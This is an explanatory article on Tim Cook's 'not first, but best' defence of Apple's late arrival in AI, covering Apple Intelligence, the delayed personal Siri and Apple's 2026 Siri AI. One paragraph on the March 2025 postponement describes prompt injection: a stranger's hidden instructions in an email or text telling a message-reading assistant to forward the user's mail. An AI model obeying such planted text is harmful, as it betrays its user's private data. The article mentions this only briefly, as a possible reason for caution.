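# Tim Cook's defence of Apple's late arrival in AI

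## What Tim Cook said and where Apple stood at the time

In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine published an interview in which Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, responded to criticism that the company was late to artificial intelligence (AI). "We're perfectly fine with not being first," Cook said. He argued that getting a product right takes time, and that Apple would rather take that time than rush a product out.

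Critics called Apple late to AI because its rivals had moved first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text, in November 2022. Google, Microsoft and Meta followed with chatbots, AI chips and AI software of their own while Apple, in the words of Quartz, "stayed quiet". Apple did not announce its own AI features, called Apple Intelligence, until June 2024.

Ben Cohen of the *Journal* had talked with Cook that summer at Caffè Macs, the canteen on Apple's campus in Cupertino, California. His article, "Tim Cook on Why Apple's Huge Bets Will Pay Off", went up on Sunday 20 October, according to Elmer-DeWitt's *The WSJ Magazine's big puffy Tim Cook profile begs the question* (2024). The setting was friendly, since the profile ran in the magazine's annual Innovators issue and Cook was to receive one of the *Journal*'s Innovator Awards the week after, according to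 Above Avalon's *Thoughts on the Tim Cook Profile in WSJ Magazine* (2024). The technology writer M.G. Siegler also called the profile "puffy" in *Apple Claps Back*, though he was otherwise fairly warm about Apple's products.

Many Apple followers read Cook's defence a day later, on 21 October, in Ben Lovejoy's 9to5Mac article *Tim Cook defends Apple coming late to AI with four words*. Cohen had written a broad profile of Cook, while Lovejoy focused on Cook's answer to the critics. Lovejoy also pointed to a report from the previous day that many people inside Apple agreed with those critics. iClarified's *Tim Cook on AI* (2024) cited internal estimates that Apple was about two years behind its competitors.

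### Whose four words they were

Cohen presented the four words "Not first, but best" as close to a complete explanation of Apple, a philosophy Cohen had heard "over and over" from Cook and other Apple executives. The phrase appears in Cohen's narration, not in a quotation from Cook.

Within a day, other outlets were attributing the slogan to different people. MacRumors' *Tim Cook Admits Truth About Vision Pro Following Lackluster Sales* (2024) credited it to Cohen, Quartz to Cook and other executives jointly, and Thurrott's *Tim Cook* to Cook alone. The safest reading is that the slogan is Cohen's summary of what people at Apple kept saying, and that Cook plainly agreed with it. Siegler thought it was the message Apple wanted readers to take from the profile, and wrote that anyone who had followed Apple for long already knew the idea. So Cook was applying a general company rule to AI rather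 than making a new argument specific to AI.

Cook's actual words were longer and a little more careful than the slogan. He told Cohen that "it takes a while to get it really great" because the work needs many rounds of revision and attention to every detail. Being both first and best would be "fantastic", he said, but if Apple could manage only one, "there's no doubt around here". He said that if you asked 100 people at the company, all 100 would choose being best.

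On AI, Cook conceded that "we weren't the first to do intelligence," but said Apple had done it "in a way that we think is the best for the customer". In 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook has surprising definitions of ‘success’ for Apple Intelligence* (2024), Ryan Christoffel focused on the last three words, observing that Cook was claiming only that Apple's AI served its customers best, not that it was the best AI. A company could truthfully make that claim with weaker technology than its rivals' if its product was easier to use, say, or kept private data safer. The claim is also harder to check than a claim to have the best AI, since no benchmark measures what is best for a customer.

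The interview contained bolder statements too. Cook had stopped reading long emails in full and relied on the summaries that Apple Intelligence wrote. "If I can save time here and there," Cook said in a passage that Cult of Mac's *Tim Cook reapplies ‘not first, but best’ mantra to Apple Intelligence* reproduced, the savings become significant over a week or a month. Then: "It's changed my life. It really has." The profile ends with a detail that sits oddly beside this. Cohen sent Cook an unexpected email, timed to arrive before 5 a.m., and had an answer at 5:34. Cook had typed it without help from Apple Intelligence. (Summarising mail and writing it are separate features, so there is no contradiction, but the life-changing part was evidently the reading.)

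Cohen also asked whether the new features would change the experience of using Apple's products profoundly, slightly or not at all. "Profoundly different," Cook answered. In Cohen's paraphrase, Cook ranked Apple Intelligence with the iPhone's touch interface and the iPod's click wheel, the circular control that let people scroll through a thousand songs with a thumb. Cook said people would look back on Apple Intelligence as "one of these air pockets" that had put them "on a different technology curve".

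The iPod and the iPhone suit Cook's argument because the iPod was not the first music player and the iPhone was not the first smartphone. But both were products that people could hold and judge, and Apple Intelligence was not in that position in October 2024.

### What customers could use that day

On the day of Lovejoy's report, iPhone 16 owners using the standard software had none of these features, though the phone had been on sale since 20 September. Quartz pointed out that new iPhones usually come with the new software already installed, but Apple was going to add Apple Intelligence through an update later in October. That update, iOS 18.1, which Apple had just confirmed for the following week, would bring only the first batch of features. Others might not arrive until 2025, according to Digital Trends' *Tim Cook wants you to know he’s confident in Apple’s AI future*, and the improved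 version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was among those due that year. The only iPhones that could run any of it were the iPhone 15 Pro models and later ones, so people with older iPhones would have to buy a new one.

Cook was praising the software before its release. Some members of the public also had it, because Apple had let them install test versions of iOS 18.1. One of them commented under the MacRumors article in October that the summaries "routinely" missed the tone and intent of messages, and found it laughable that a chief executive would rely on them. One reader's complaint is weak evidence, but Cook had more reason than most to be pleased with the software.

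Apple had marketed the phone on these features anyway. Lovejoy wrote that the launch "was all about Apple Intelligence". iPhone in Canada's *Apple Fifth Avenue Flaunts Apple Intelligence, But Skips Launch Day* (2024) reported that Apple lit the edges of its glass-cube store on Fifth Avenue in New York in the colours of the upcoming Siri for launch day. In its launch notice, Apple (2024) offered shoppers staff help with "learning about Apple Intelligence", a month before they could use it. MacRumors' *Tim Cook and Jimmy Fallon Talk iPhones and Hot Dog Predictions* (2024) reported that Cook walked to the store that day with the television host Jimmy Fallon and promoted the email summaries then too.

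Cohen, who was at the store, noted that Apple Intelligence was neither the first nor the best at that moment, according to prog.world's *Apple Intelligence could be on par with the iPod's scroll wheel*, a free translation of the profile. Posters for it hung all over the shop, but the phone's most attractive new feature was at least a month away and further parts would come only the next year. Cohen added that neither the shoppers nor Cook seemed to mind. Thurrott quotes Cook's reply in the original English. In "the longness of time", Cook said, "I don't think it will be even a footnote."

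Cook's prediction was reasonable for the delay he had in mind, since nobody now resents waiting a few weeks for email summaries. It is less reasonable for the improved Siri, which Apple did not deliver in the year it had promised.

Apple's share price fell by nearly 2% on the day in June when the company announced the features, then rose by more than 5% the next morning, Fortune (2024) reported. Cohen put the second day's gain in Apple's value at more than $200 billion. Analysts hoped that unusually many people would replace their phones to get the new software. But on the Sunday of the profile, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies warned that the features would probably do little for iPhone sales that quarter.

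### The terms of the argument

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request. A chatbot or assistant of this kind runs on a language model, a trained program that produces text by predicting it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. Much of the dispute about Apple is about whether a company needs its own frontier model to offer the best assistant or can do as well with another company's.

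Apple Intelligence, the set of features Apple announced in June 2024, included tools to summarise, proofread and rewrite text and to make new emoji from a typed description. It also gave users access to ChatGPT from their devices. Siri AI, the rebuilt Siri that Apple announced in June 2026, relies in part on Google's models. Apple has hoped to add personal context to Siri, which means drawing on a user's own messages, mail, calendar and apps to answer a request. An outside chatbot cannot easily match this. For example, if someone asks when a relative's flight lands, an assistant with personal context can look for the flight number in the user's email, while a chatbot that can search only the web needs the user to provide it.

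Material like that is private, so it matters where the model runs. On-device processing means running it on the phone or computer itself instead of a remote server. This keeps the user's data on the device but requires a smaller model, because a phone has limited memory and power. For more demanding requests, Apple has Private Cloud Compute, which runs them on servers and is designed to keep user data from Apple and others. When Cook spoke of what was best for the customer, this kind of privacy was a large part of what Apple had to offer.

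Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. A pioneer is the first firm to sell a kind of product, and a late entrant starts selling it after others have established it. Cook's rule amounts to a claim that a careful late entrant can beat a pioneer. A commodity is a good that several suppliers offer in much the same quality, so buyers choose by price. If language models become commodities, Apple can buy them cheaply and loses little by having started late. If they do not, Apple depends on a supplier that may also be a rival.

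### From ChatGPT to Cook's handover

- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **10 June 2024.** Apple announces Apple Intelligence at its annual developers conference.
- **20 September 2024.** The iPhone 16 goes on sale without the AI features.
- **20 and 21 October 2024.** *WSJ Magazine* publishes Cohen's profile of Cook, and 9to5Mac reports it the next day.
- **Late October 2024.** Apple releases the first Apple Intelligence features. Looking back, Fortune (2026) described this first attempt as one that people widely considered a misstep.
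- **April 2026.** Apple announces that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, will succeed Cook.
- **8 June 2026.** Apple announces Siri AI at Cook's last developers conference as chief executive. The Associated Press, in Scripps News' *Apple unveils an upgraded Siri voice assistant with new AI features* (2026), still describes a company trying to catch up with its rivals.
- **1 September 2026.** Ternus takes over, and Cook becomes executive chairman, a role in which, as MacRumors' *Tim Cook Shares Community Letter After Announcing Plans to Step Down* (2026) explained, Cook continues to advise the company.

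The first two entries are nineteen months apart, and Cook was defending that delay. By the time Apple announced Siri AI, about three and a half years had passed since ChatGPT's release.

### What Cook said in August 2026

In the public record of his last month as chief executive, Cook talks about subjects other than Apple's late arrival in AI. On 13 August, CBS News interviewed him as part of its coverage of a new Apple manufacturing centre in Houston, Texas, and asked what his legacy stood for. According to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Reflects on His Legacy in Final Weeks as Apple CEO* (2026), Cook answered that other people describe a person's legacy, and that he hoped to be described as "a good and decent man". The exchange did not mention AI.

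Neither the farewell memo that Cook sent to Apple's staff on 31 August 2026 nor his short public post from the same day mentions AI. Cook thanked the staff, praised Ternus and wrote that Apple was proof that "culture triumphs over everything". Miller (2026) first published the memo in *Read Tim Cook’s full memo to Apple employees on his last day*, and MacRumors' *Tim Cook Comments on His Final Day as Apple CEO* (2026) reprinted it along with the post. Cook had addressed Apple's lateness at a staff meeting in August 2025, where he said "We've rarely been first", as MacRumors' *Tim Cook Defends Apple's AI Delay* (2025) reported.

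Axios raised the subject of AI at the handover. Its article *Tim Cook's legacy hinges on Apple's AI bet* (1 September 2026) predicted that in ten years people would probably judge Cook on an AI strategy whose results were only starting to show, rather than on his other successes and failures. It listed as successes the growth of Apple's market value to more than $4 trillion and its subscription sales, and as failures the abandoned car project and the Vision Pro, a $3,500 headset that never found a mass market.

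## The case for being best and not first

Cook never set out his defence as a single argument. Anyone who wants the whole of it has to piece it together from interviews, a staff meeting and Apple's quarterly calls with financial analysts. In its most favourable form, it runs like this:

1. A good product needs many rounds of revision, and revision takes time.
2. A poor early release harms the people who use it and damages the brand.
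3. Apple's customers will wait for the better version.
4. Apple can add privacy and integration to AI in a way that its rivals cannot.
5. A company that cannot be both first and best should choose to be best.

If all five are true, Apple was right to come late, provided it ends up with the best product.

Only the last is purely a statement of priority. No evidence could refute it, because it describes what Apple values. The others are factual claims, although the one about poor early releases also involves a judgment about how bad they are compared with late ones. Cook's statement that 100 out of 100 Apple employees would choose being best is evidence of the company's priorities, but doesn't support the factual claims.

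The claim about revision is easy to accept for the kind of assistant Apple wanted to build. An assistant that misreads an email and gives the wrong flight time can leave someone waiting at the airport, a more serious error than a chatbot's wrong answer to a trivia question. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, described one such revision to staff in August 2025. Apple had tried to build the improved Siri by merging two systems, one for existing commands such as setting timers and one based on language models. Federighi said this approach "wasn't going to get us to Apple quality", according to The Star's *Apple CEO tells staff AI is ‘ours to grab’* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's report of the meeting. Apple moved all of Siri to a new architecture instead.

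Apple provided good evidence for Cook's premise that poor early releases do harm. PYMNTS's *Apple Needs ‘Time’ to Upgrade Siri; Services Revenue Dampened by Cost Hikes* reported that Apple Intelligence had produced news alerts with invented content. This is arguably worse than a wrong answer from a chatbot, since an alert reaches people who never asked the AI anything. The episode also means that Apple broke Cook's rule within months of the interview.

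Cook's confidence that customers would wait rested on his belief that smartphones would remain important. In December 2024 he told WIRED that Apple expected the smartphone to last "a very long time" (MacRumors, *Apple CEO Tim Cook Opens Up About AI Plans, Vision Pro Future*). When an analyst asked the following July whether AI might make people much less dependent on screens, Cook replied that new devices would probably complement the iPhone, not replace it (Snell, 2025, *This is Tim*). If so, a customer disappointed by Siri can use ChatGPT on an iPhone and still buy the next one. But if new devices do replace the phone, every year of delay gives rivals more time to sell them to Apple's customers.

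Siegler saw less room for patience. He argued in October 2024 that people were about to start using Apple Intelligence every day, so it needed to be the best "fast". A mediocre feature that summarises all of someone's messages is harder to ignore than a missing one.

### What Apple could add

Cook's argument about privacy and integration is the most substantial part of his case because it gives a reason why Apple in particular could arrive late and still win, while his other premises would apply to any careful company.

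Integration matters because Apple makes the device, its operating system and many of the apps on it. When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, it listed personal context and "onscreen awareness", which lets the assistant use what is on the display. A user can ask about the message they are reading without copying it into a chatbot.

An assistant with that much access is useful only to people who trust it. Apple tries to earn that trust with on-device processing and Private Cloud Compute. As SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Apple said it uses personal data to complete a request, not to train models or build profiles of users. In its press release, which 01net reproduced as *Apple introduces Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant*, Apple also said that Private Cloud Compute does not store the data and that outside experts can verify the company's privacy promise. Apple's argument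 for integration therefore depends on its argument for privacy, because the assistant needs personal data to be useful and people need a reason to allow that access.

In *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026), a transcript of his last earnings call, Cook also calls the ability to answer some requests on the device "sort of a competitive weapon". He does not elaborate, but the likely advantage is that Apple does not have to pay for a server when the phone does the work.

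Rivals can match some of this, however. The integration argument works well against OpenAI, which has no phone operating system, but much less well against Google, which makes Android, Gmail and a calendar, and also supplies models for Siri AI. Against Google, Apple has to rely more on privacy, and even there its control is incomplete. According to *Big Apple Intelligence updates*, from the newsletter appletreats, Private Cloud Compute will also run on Google's servers. Nvidia technology will protect the data, and outside researchers will be able to inspect the server software. Apple could still keep its privacy promise, but that would depend on safeguards inside another company's data centres.

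Regulators can also limit the value of Apple's integration to customers. Cook acknowledged on the July 2026 call that Apple had been unable to arrange to launch Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad in the European Union, where different rules apply to the Mac. In China, Apple had only just received approval for the original Apple Intelligence features.

### 2023: AI was already in the products

Cook began with other arguments. On 4 May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared, an analyst asked him about generative AI. In the transcript by Six Colors (2023), a site that covers Apple, Cook says it is important to be "deliberate and thoughtful" and that "a number of issues" still need sorting out. He adds that Apple has been putting AI into its products for years, and names fall detection, crash detection and ECG heart monitoring, which he credits with saving lives.

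Cook gave much the same answer in August, when an analyst remarked that Apple did not talk about AI much. He said that AI and machine learning were "integral to virtually every product that we build" and that Apple had been researching generative AI for years, according to another Six Colors transcript (2023). *Tim Cook answers critics* (Hetzner, 2023) cites a MarketWatch count of six references to AI on Apple's call, all in that exchange, compared with 73 on Microsoft's and 90 on Alphabet's. In November, Fortune (2023) remarked that Cook used nearly the same words on every call.

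Cook was right that fall detection uses AI, but the analysts were asking about software that writes and converses. Fall detection recognises a pattern in the readings from a watch's sensors. Cook could deny that Apple was late only by using "AI" in a broad sense, and by choosing such examples he conceded that Apple had no generative product to show.

By October 2024 Apple had announced Apple Intelligence, and Cook changed his answer. He admitted that Apple had not been first and defended the quality of its product instead. In doing so, he accepted the critics' view of which kind of AI counted. Thurrott noted that Cook also called the product "AI for the rest of us", adapting an early Macintosh slogan. With that phrase he was claiming to make AI accessible to ordinary people, not to have the most capable model.

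Two months later, Cook told WIRED that the technology was "good enough" for Apple to deliver it to people and change their lives. His answer shows that he was judging the technology more by its usefulness to customers than by its place in the AI race. The question was about human-level AI, so it would be unfair to read "good enough" as a retreat from "best".

### 2025: something Apple still had to win

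The delay to Siri made the argument harder to defend. On the 1 May 2025 call, transcribed in *This is Tim* (Snell, 2025), Cook said Apple needed more time for the personal Siri features to meet "our high-quality bar". Fortune (2025) reported that Federighi repeated the phrase at the developers conference in June. Both seemed to be repeating the October argument for putting quality ahead of speed. But when an analyst pressed Cook for reasons, he answered, according to PYMNTS, "It's just taking a bit longer than we thought."

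In October 2024, Cook had described Apple's lateness as the result of a choice, but in this answer he said that Apple had set a schedule and missed it. A company can miss a schedule because its standards are high or because it misjudged the work, and the phrase "high-quality bar" covers both.

Apple's account of its spending also changed. When the same analyst asked whether research spending was the problem, Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, replied that "we don't underinvest in our business", as quoted by Wccftech. Three months later, on 31 July, Cook said that Apple was "significantly growing" its investment in AI. According to Snell, he also said that Apple was moving "a fair number of people" to AI work and was open to buying companies that could speed it up. Parekh may have been sincere, since plans change. Still, by the summer Apple was treating its position as a problem that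 needed more money and people as well as more time.

Cook told staff the next day, 1 August, that AI was "as big or bigger" than the internet or the smartphone and that Apple had to do it. "This is sort of ours to grab," he said, and promised the necessary investment. He said Apple had rarely been first, as there was a PC before the Mac, a smartphone before the iPhone, tablets before the iPad and an MP3 player before the iPod. Apple had then invented the "modern" versions, he said, and he felt the same way about AI.

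The comparison concedes more than the October interview did. Nobody needs to grab what they already hold. Ten months earlier Cook had said that Apple had already done AI in the way that was best for the customer, and now he was placing the company at the point before its iPod or iPhone had arrived. The evidence he offered had changed too. In October he could point to features that were about to come out, but in August he relied mostly on Apple's history with other products. (Whether that history is a good guide to AI is a separate matter.)

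The Star reports that Cook urged employees to adopt AI tools faster in their own work, because the alternative was "to be left behind, and we can't do that". He was talking about how Apple works, not what it sells, but the remark is still awkward for a defence that depends on lateness doing Apple little harm.

It was also unclear whether Apple would build the best product from its own technology. MacRumors wrote on the day of the meeting that Apple had talked with the AI companies Perplexity and Mistral about an acquisition, and had discussed using models from OpenAI or Anthropic in Siri.

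### 2026: spending, and then integration

By spring 2026 Cook was answering critics partly by pointing to Apple's spending. In an interview around the time of the 30 April earnings call, Fox Business put to him the view that Apple was behind in AI. He replied that the company's spending had "ramped significantly", and that it used "a hybrid model" of its own data centres and other companies'. *Apple chief Tim Cook says it was the 'right time'* (2026) also reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together had forecast more than $700 billion in spending for the year, much of it on AI data centres.

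By citing Apple's spending, Cook accepted that resources were part of the contest, since spending would be irrelevant if Apple were late only because it was careful. He also accepted that Apple would meet some of its needs with other companies' machines and models. On the earnings call covered in *This is Tim (and John and Kevan)* (Snell, 2026), he said the collaboration with Google was going well, alongside Apple's independent work.

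The argument survives Apple's reliance on Google, but in a narrower form. Apple now needs to make the best product around a model rather than the best model. Cook said on the same call that Apple Intelligence was "not AI as a standalone feature" but a part of using the devices, which fits this narrower claim well. How safe the claim is depends on whether language models become commodities. An analyst asked Cook about this in July 2025, and he declined to say which parts of AI he expected to become commodities because the answer would reveal some of Apple's strategy.

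Cook gave the fullest version of this defence on his final earnings call, on 30 July 2026. He called it "a very big idea" to have AI that is private, draws on personal context and works across the whole operating system. He said Apple had begun laying the groundwork in 2017, when it introduced the Neural Engine, the part of its chips that handles AI calculations.

That date puts Apple's start about five years before ChatGPT and recalls the 2023 answer that Apple had been working on AI all along. This is partly true, since a phone cannot run a useful model without suitable hardware. But a long head start in chips does not explain why the assistant was late. If anything, it makes the delay more puzzling and suggests that Apple fell behind in software.

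Cook also said on that call that Apple had created "the world's best hardware to experience AI", whether people used Siri AI or another company's product. This is a much safer position than the one he took in 2024, because Apple can hold it even if customers prefer ChatGPT. It also allows that the best assistant on an iPhone may be someone else's. That week he had "nothing negative" to say about open-source models either, according to Fox Business' *Apple posts record June quarter as iPhone sales surge* (2026), which concluded that Apple would be pragmatic about whose models it used.

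He was less sure about cost. In December 2024 he had told WIRED that Apple had never considered charging for Apple Intelligence, which he saw as a basic feature like multitouch. In July 2026 he expected that heavy users of Siri AI would be able to buy a higher tier of iCloud+, Apple's online storage subscription. He said it was "a bit uncertain at the moment" how that income would compare with the cost of running the service.

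### When the defence became testable

"Best, not first" excuses a late product only if the product turns out to be the best. Many people probably shared Cook's priority, but in October 2024 it was too early for anyone to know whether Apple's AI would be the best.

The rule also has no deadline. As long as a product is unreleased, its maker can say that it is not yet good enough, so any delay fits the rule. Cook used the rule in 2024 to explain why Apple had taken so long and in 2025 to explain why it needed more time. The defence became testable on 14 September 2026, when Apple announced that Siri AI had arrived.

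The meaning of "best" has changed so much that a fair test has to define it. The reasonable standard is the one Cook gave in 2024, what is best for the customer. By that standard, Siri AI should handle everyday requests, especially those that involve a person's own information, better than the other assistants that person could use. "Best" should not mean the best hardware, because the critics' complaint was about Apple's AI. Siri AI also doesn't have to beat every frontier model at mathematics or programming, since Cook never promised that.

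Even a good result would not settle whether Apple needed to wait. OpenAI and Google also revised their products many times, but they did much of it after release, when the public found the faults. The need for revision therefore supports a late release only if early versions do serious harm. Apple could not improve the click wheel on an iPod it had already sold, but it can update software after release. Cook's case is strongest where mistakes are harmful, as with an assistant that acts on private messages. It is weaker for a tool that rewrites a paragraph, because the user can see a bad result and discard it.

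The defence also assumes that Apple held its product back until it was ready. In August 2023 Cook said, "We tend to announce things as they come to market," and that he would like to stick to that. Ten months later Apple announced an improved Siri that it could not yet deliver. One reader commenting on MacRumors' report of the 2025 staff meeting objected that Apple had this time tried to be among the first "and flopped". The most popular comment was that Apple had made a promise and gone back on it, and that being first had never been the issue.

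## The case that Apple failed to build what it had promised

Apple's critics say the company announced a new Siri before it could build one, used it to sell phones, missed its own dates and then called the delay patience. If they are right, Apple did not choose to wait, and "best, not first" does not explain why Siri was late.

Most of the critics' evidence concerns the delay to the personal version of Siri, which came after Cook defended Apple's nineteen-month delay in October 2024. At that time, Apple still expected to release the new Siri within months, so Cook had no Siri delay to excuse. Some of the evidence also bears on why Apple was late in the first place.

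### The Siri that Apple showed in June 2024

When Apple (2024) announced the new Siri on 10 June 2024, it promised some modest improvements that it went on to deliver. People could type their requests, stumble over a word and still be understood, and ask a follow-up question without repeating the first one.

The personal features were more ambitious. If a friend texted a new address, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card" and Siri would take the address from the screen. Siri would send someone the photos from Saturday's barbecue, or play a podcast that a friend had recommended, even if the user had forgotten whether the recommendation came by text or email. It would also answer "When is Mom's flight landing?" using live flight tracking.

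In Ulanoff's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025), Federighi described the two main parts of the system. The semantic index is an on-device catalogue that lets software find things by meaning as well as exact wording. App intents are actions that an app lets Siri carry out. To play the podcast, Siri has to understand the request, search the user's messages and mail, pick the right item and get an app to play it, and a mistake at any step spoils the result.

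Apple was vague in public about when all this would arrive. In its press release, the company promised a test version of Apple Intelligence that autumn, with "some features" to follow over the next year. But Federighi told Ulanoff that, internally, Apple had expected to finish the personal features by December 2024, or by spring 2025 if that proved too soon.

Reporters at the June event could not judge how far along the work was. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, attended Apple's press briefings. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Rotten in Cupertino*, he recalled that Apple staff demonstrated many Apple Intelligence features live, but none of the personal Siri features. The public saw those only in a video, which included the question about the mother's flight. In remarks quoted by 9to5Mac, Gruber later called it a concept video, not a demonstration, and "a sign of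 a company in disarray".

### What some people inside Apple thought

In October 2024, Lovejoy set Cook's defence beside a report by Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg. Gurman wrote that some people at Apple believed its generative AI was more than two years behind the industry's leaders. According to the extracts in TechRadar's *Apple Intelligence could already be two years behind ChatGPT*, internal studies found that ChatGPT was 25% more accurate than "Apple's Siri" and could answer 30% more questions.

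Nobody outside Apple has confirmed those figures. Several outlets repeated them, but all relied on the same newsletter and disagreed about what Apple had tested. MacRumors' *Gurman* (2024) described the comparison as one with "the new Siri", while Gurman's own wording could equally mean the existing Siri. The phrase "25% more accurate" is also ambiguous. If Siri answered 60% of the questions correctly, ChatGPT could have scored 75% if the difference was relative, or 85% if it was in percentage points.

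Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about the personal features. They measure how well each system answered questions, which was ChatGPT's main function, and Apple was about to offer ChatGPT through Siri for that anyway.

The two-year estimate is more useful to the critics than the test scores, because it concerns Apple's technology and not its release dates. A company that holds back a finished product to polish it is late to market, but its technology may not be behind. If the employees were right, Apple's technology was behind too, which is directly relevant to Cook's defence of the delay. Still, this was the opinion of "some" unnamed employees, and Gurman added that Apple could catch up quickly because it can send new features to many devices at once.

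### The postponement of March 2025

On 7 March 2025 an Apple spokeswoman, Jacqueline Roy, sent Gruber a statement, which TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025) reprinted. Apple first described the improvements it had already made to Siri, then wrote, "It's going to take us longer than we thought to deliver on these features". It now expected to release them "in the coming year". TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* gave the full statement, which did not mention quality or a decision to wait. Apple also withdrew its advertisements for the personal Siri after they had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026).

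Five days later Gruber published "Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino", probably the best-known attack on Apple over the delay. Gruber had covered the company for more than twenty years and thought the episode had "damaged" its credibility, according to MacRumors' *John Gruber Says 'Something is Rotten' at Apple* (2025). He wrote that being late on AI and having an embarrassing delay were both problems, but that problems happen. The fiasco, he wrote, was that "Apple pitched a story that wasn't true", and that some people at the company must have known it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced the passage on his blog.

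Gruber could have accepted everything Cook said about not being first and still made his complaint. He suggested that if the features existed in some form, Apple could have answered him by showing a few writers what worked and what did not when it announced the delay, but Apple did not do so.

The best evidence for Apple's side came from a private meeting that same month. Robby Walker, then in charge of Siri, told his staff that the personal features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to extracts that Willison published on 14 March from Gurman's report. Walker said Apple wanted to maintain high standards and that the features were not ready for the public, "even though our competitors might have launched them in this state or worse".

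At that rate, someone who made five personal requests a day would see one or two fail. Willison thought this unacceptable in a consumer product, and it is hard to disagree. A company that followed "best, not first" would have to hold such a product back, as Apple did.

A chain of fairly reliable steps would produce roughly the figures Walker gave. If a request needs four steps and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the request succeeds about 66% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 81% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because Apple has not published success rates for each step. But they suggest how a system could look impressive in a rehearsed example and still be far from release.

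The same figures cast doubt on Apple's account of June 2024. By March 2025 its engineers had spent about nine more months on the features, so the version Apple had when it made the video probably worked no better. So when Apple announced the personal Siri, it was predicting that it could fix an unreliable system in six to nine months, and it was wrong.

In a post on 8 March, Willison had suggested that prompt injection might be another reason for the delay. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or text in the hope that an assistant will obey them. A Siri that reads private messages and acts on them could, for instance, obey a stranger's message telling it to forward the user's mail. If Apple had held Siri back for this reason, its caution would look much better. But Willison called the idea a hunch, and Apple's executives later attributed the delay to quality.

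### The two designs

Apple gave its fullest explanation at its developers conference in June 2025. It spent little of the keynote on Siri, a silence that Forrester Research analyst Dipanjan Chatterjee called "deafening" (Liedtke, 2025, *Apple admits it’s not ready to roll out Siri AI*). Afterwards, Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, gave several interviews.

Federighi told Ulanoff that Apple had been developing two versions of Siri's architecture. Version one was working inside Apple shortly before the June 2024 conference, and the video showed it. Version two was "a deeper end-to-end architecture" that Apple already knew it would eventually want. After the conference, engineers spent months extending version one to more actions and improving its search. The improved version was still not good enough, and in spring 2025 Apple concluded that more time would not fix it.

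This matches what Federighi told staff two months later about Apple's failed attempt to merge the old command system with a new one based on language models. He did not explain in the interview why the first design had hit a limit. A likely reason is that many requests need both systems. Someone might ask Siri to set a reminder for an hour before their mother's flight lands. The old system can set the reminder, but only the new one can find the flight, so the software has to divide the request correctly and pass the right information between them. A single system that handles the whole request avoids that problem.

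Apple did not start from scratch, though. Federighi said version one was "sort of half of" version two, and that Apple was extending the newer design across all of Siri.

Joswiak rejected the "narrative" that Apple's June 2024 video showed only demoware, software made just to look good in a demonstration, as Pixel Envy's *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features* reported. Federighi told *The Wall Street Journal* that the first version "just doesn't work reliably enough to be an Apple product", according to The Verge's *Craig Federighi confirms Apple’s first attempt at an AI Siri wasn’t good* (2025). He told Ulanoff that version two was also running inside Apple, and joked that he could demonstrate it but would not.

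Federighi and Gruber may disagree less than they seem to. If software works two-thirds of the time, a video of it can show only the successful attempts. Federighi could truthfully say the software was real, and Gruber could still object that viewers couldn't tell how often it worked. Apple could have settled much of the argument with one live demonstration, but by June 2025 it had passed up several chances to give one.

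Federighi's reason for announcing the features so early is more damaging than anything he said about the software. He told Ulanoff that Apple did it because "the world wanted a really complete picture" of its plans for AI, which means Apple was responding to pressure to show that it had an answer to its rivals. A company that was perfectly fine with not being first could have waited until the features worked. Yet *Apple executives say new AI-powered Siri wasn’t ‘demoware’* quotes Federighi warning, in the same round of interviews, against rushing out "the wrong features and the wrong product just to be first". Apple followed that advice when it held back the release, but it had already announced the features before they were ready.

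Federighi also said that a chatbot "was never the goal" of Apple Intelligence, so people who complained that Apple had not produced one had misunderstood its plans. This fairly describes what Apple promised in 2024, but it looks less accurate now as an account of what Apple wanted to make. A year later Apple introduced Siri AI, a conversational assistant that could answer questions "on virtually any topic", along with the personal features it had first promised in 2024.

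### The meeting without Cook

Early in 2025, as the postponement approached, Cook's senior executives met without him to discuss what Gurman called a growing crisis, according to a June 2026 report excerpted in MacDailyNews' *The wake-up call* (2026). Those present included the operating and finance chiefs, the AI chief John Giannandrea and Mike Rockwell, who had created the Vision Pro headset. They talked about how much trouble Apple would be in without immediate changes, then tried to agree on what to recommend to Cook.

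By then, Gurman wrote, Cook had largely lost confidence in Giannandrea. Cook and several executives close to him had decided that Apple's problems with AI lay in its culture and structure as well as its leadership. Apple put Rockwell in charge of Siri and took away much of Giannandrea's portfolio. Its recruiters spent much of 2025 looking for someone to run AI models and research under Federighi, and Apple eventually hired Amar Subramanya, who had worked at Google and Microsoft. Giannandrea left in 2026.

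The account of the meeting comes from one reporter, more than a year later, and people who survive a reorganisation have reasons to describe it as a rescue. Gurman called the first Apple Intelligence and the failed Siri launch a black mark on Cook's record. MacDailyNews went well beyond his reporting when it added that Cook's handling of Siri was a primary reason he was leaving as chief executive.

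The personnel changes are harder to dispute than the conversation, and they are difficult to reconcile with a plan to wait. If Giannandrea had been carrying out a plan to wait that Cook believed in, Cook would have had no reason to lose confidence in him over the result. The executives would also have had no reason to call a crisis meeting if a deliberate delay was going to plan. They seem to have thought that Apple was failing at something it was trying to do.

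### The promise of 2026

Apple became more careful about dates after the postponement. The phrase "in the coming year" could have meant by March 2026 or at any time in 2026. *Apple WWDC Interview* (Spoonauer, 2025) reported that Apple used the phrase again at its June 2025 conference and then confirmed that it meant 2026. Federighi said Apple would name a date only when the software was ready for testers. On 30 October 2025, Cook told MSNBC that the new Siri was on track for 2026, according to AppleInsider.

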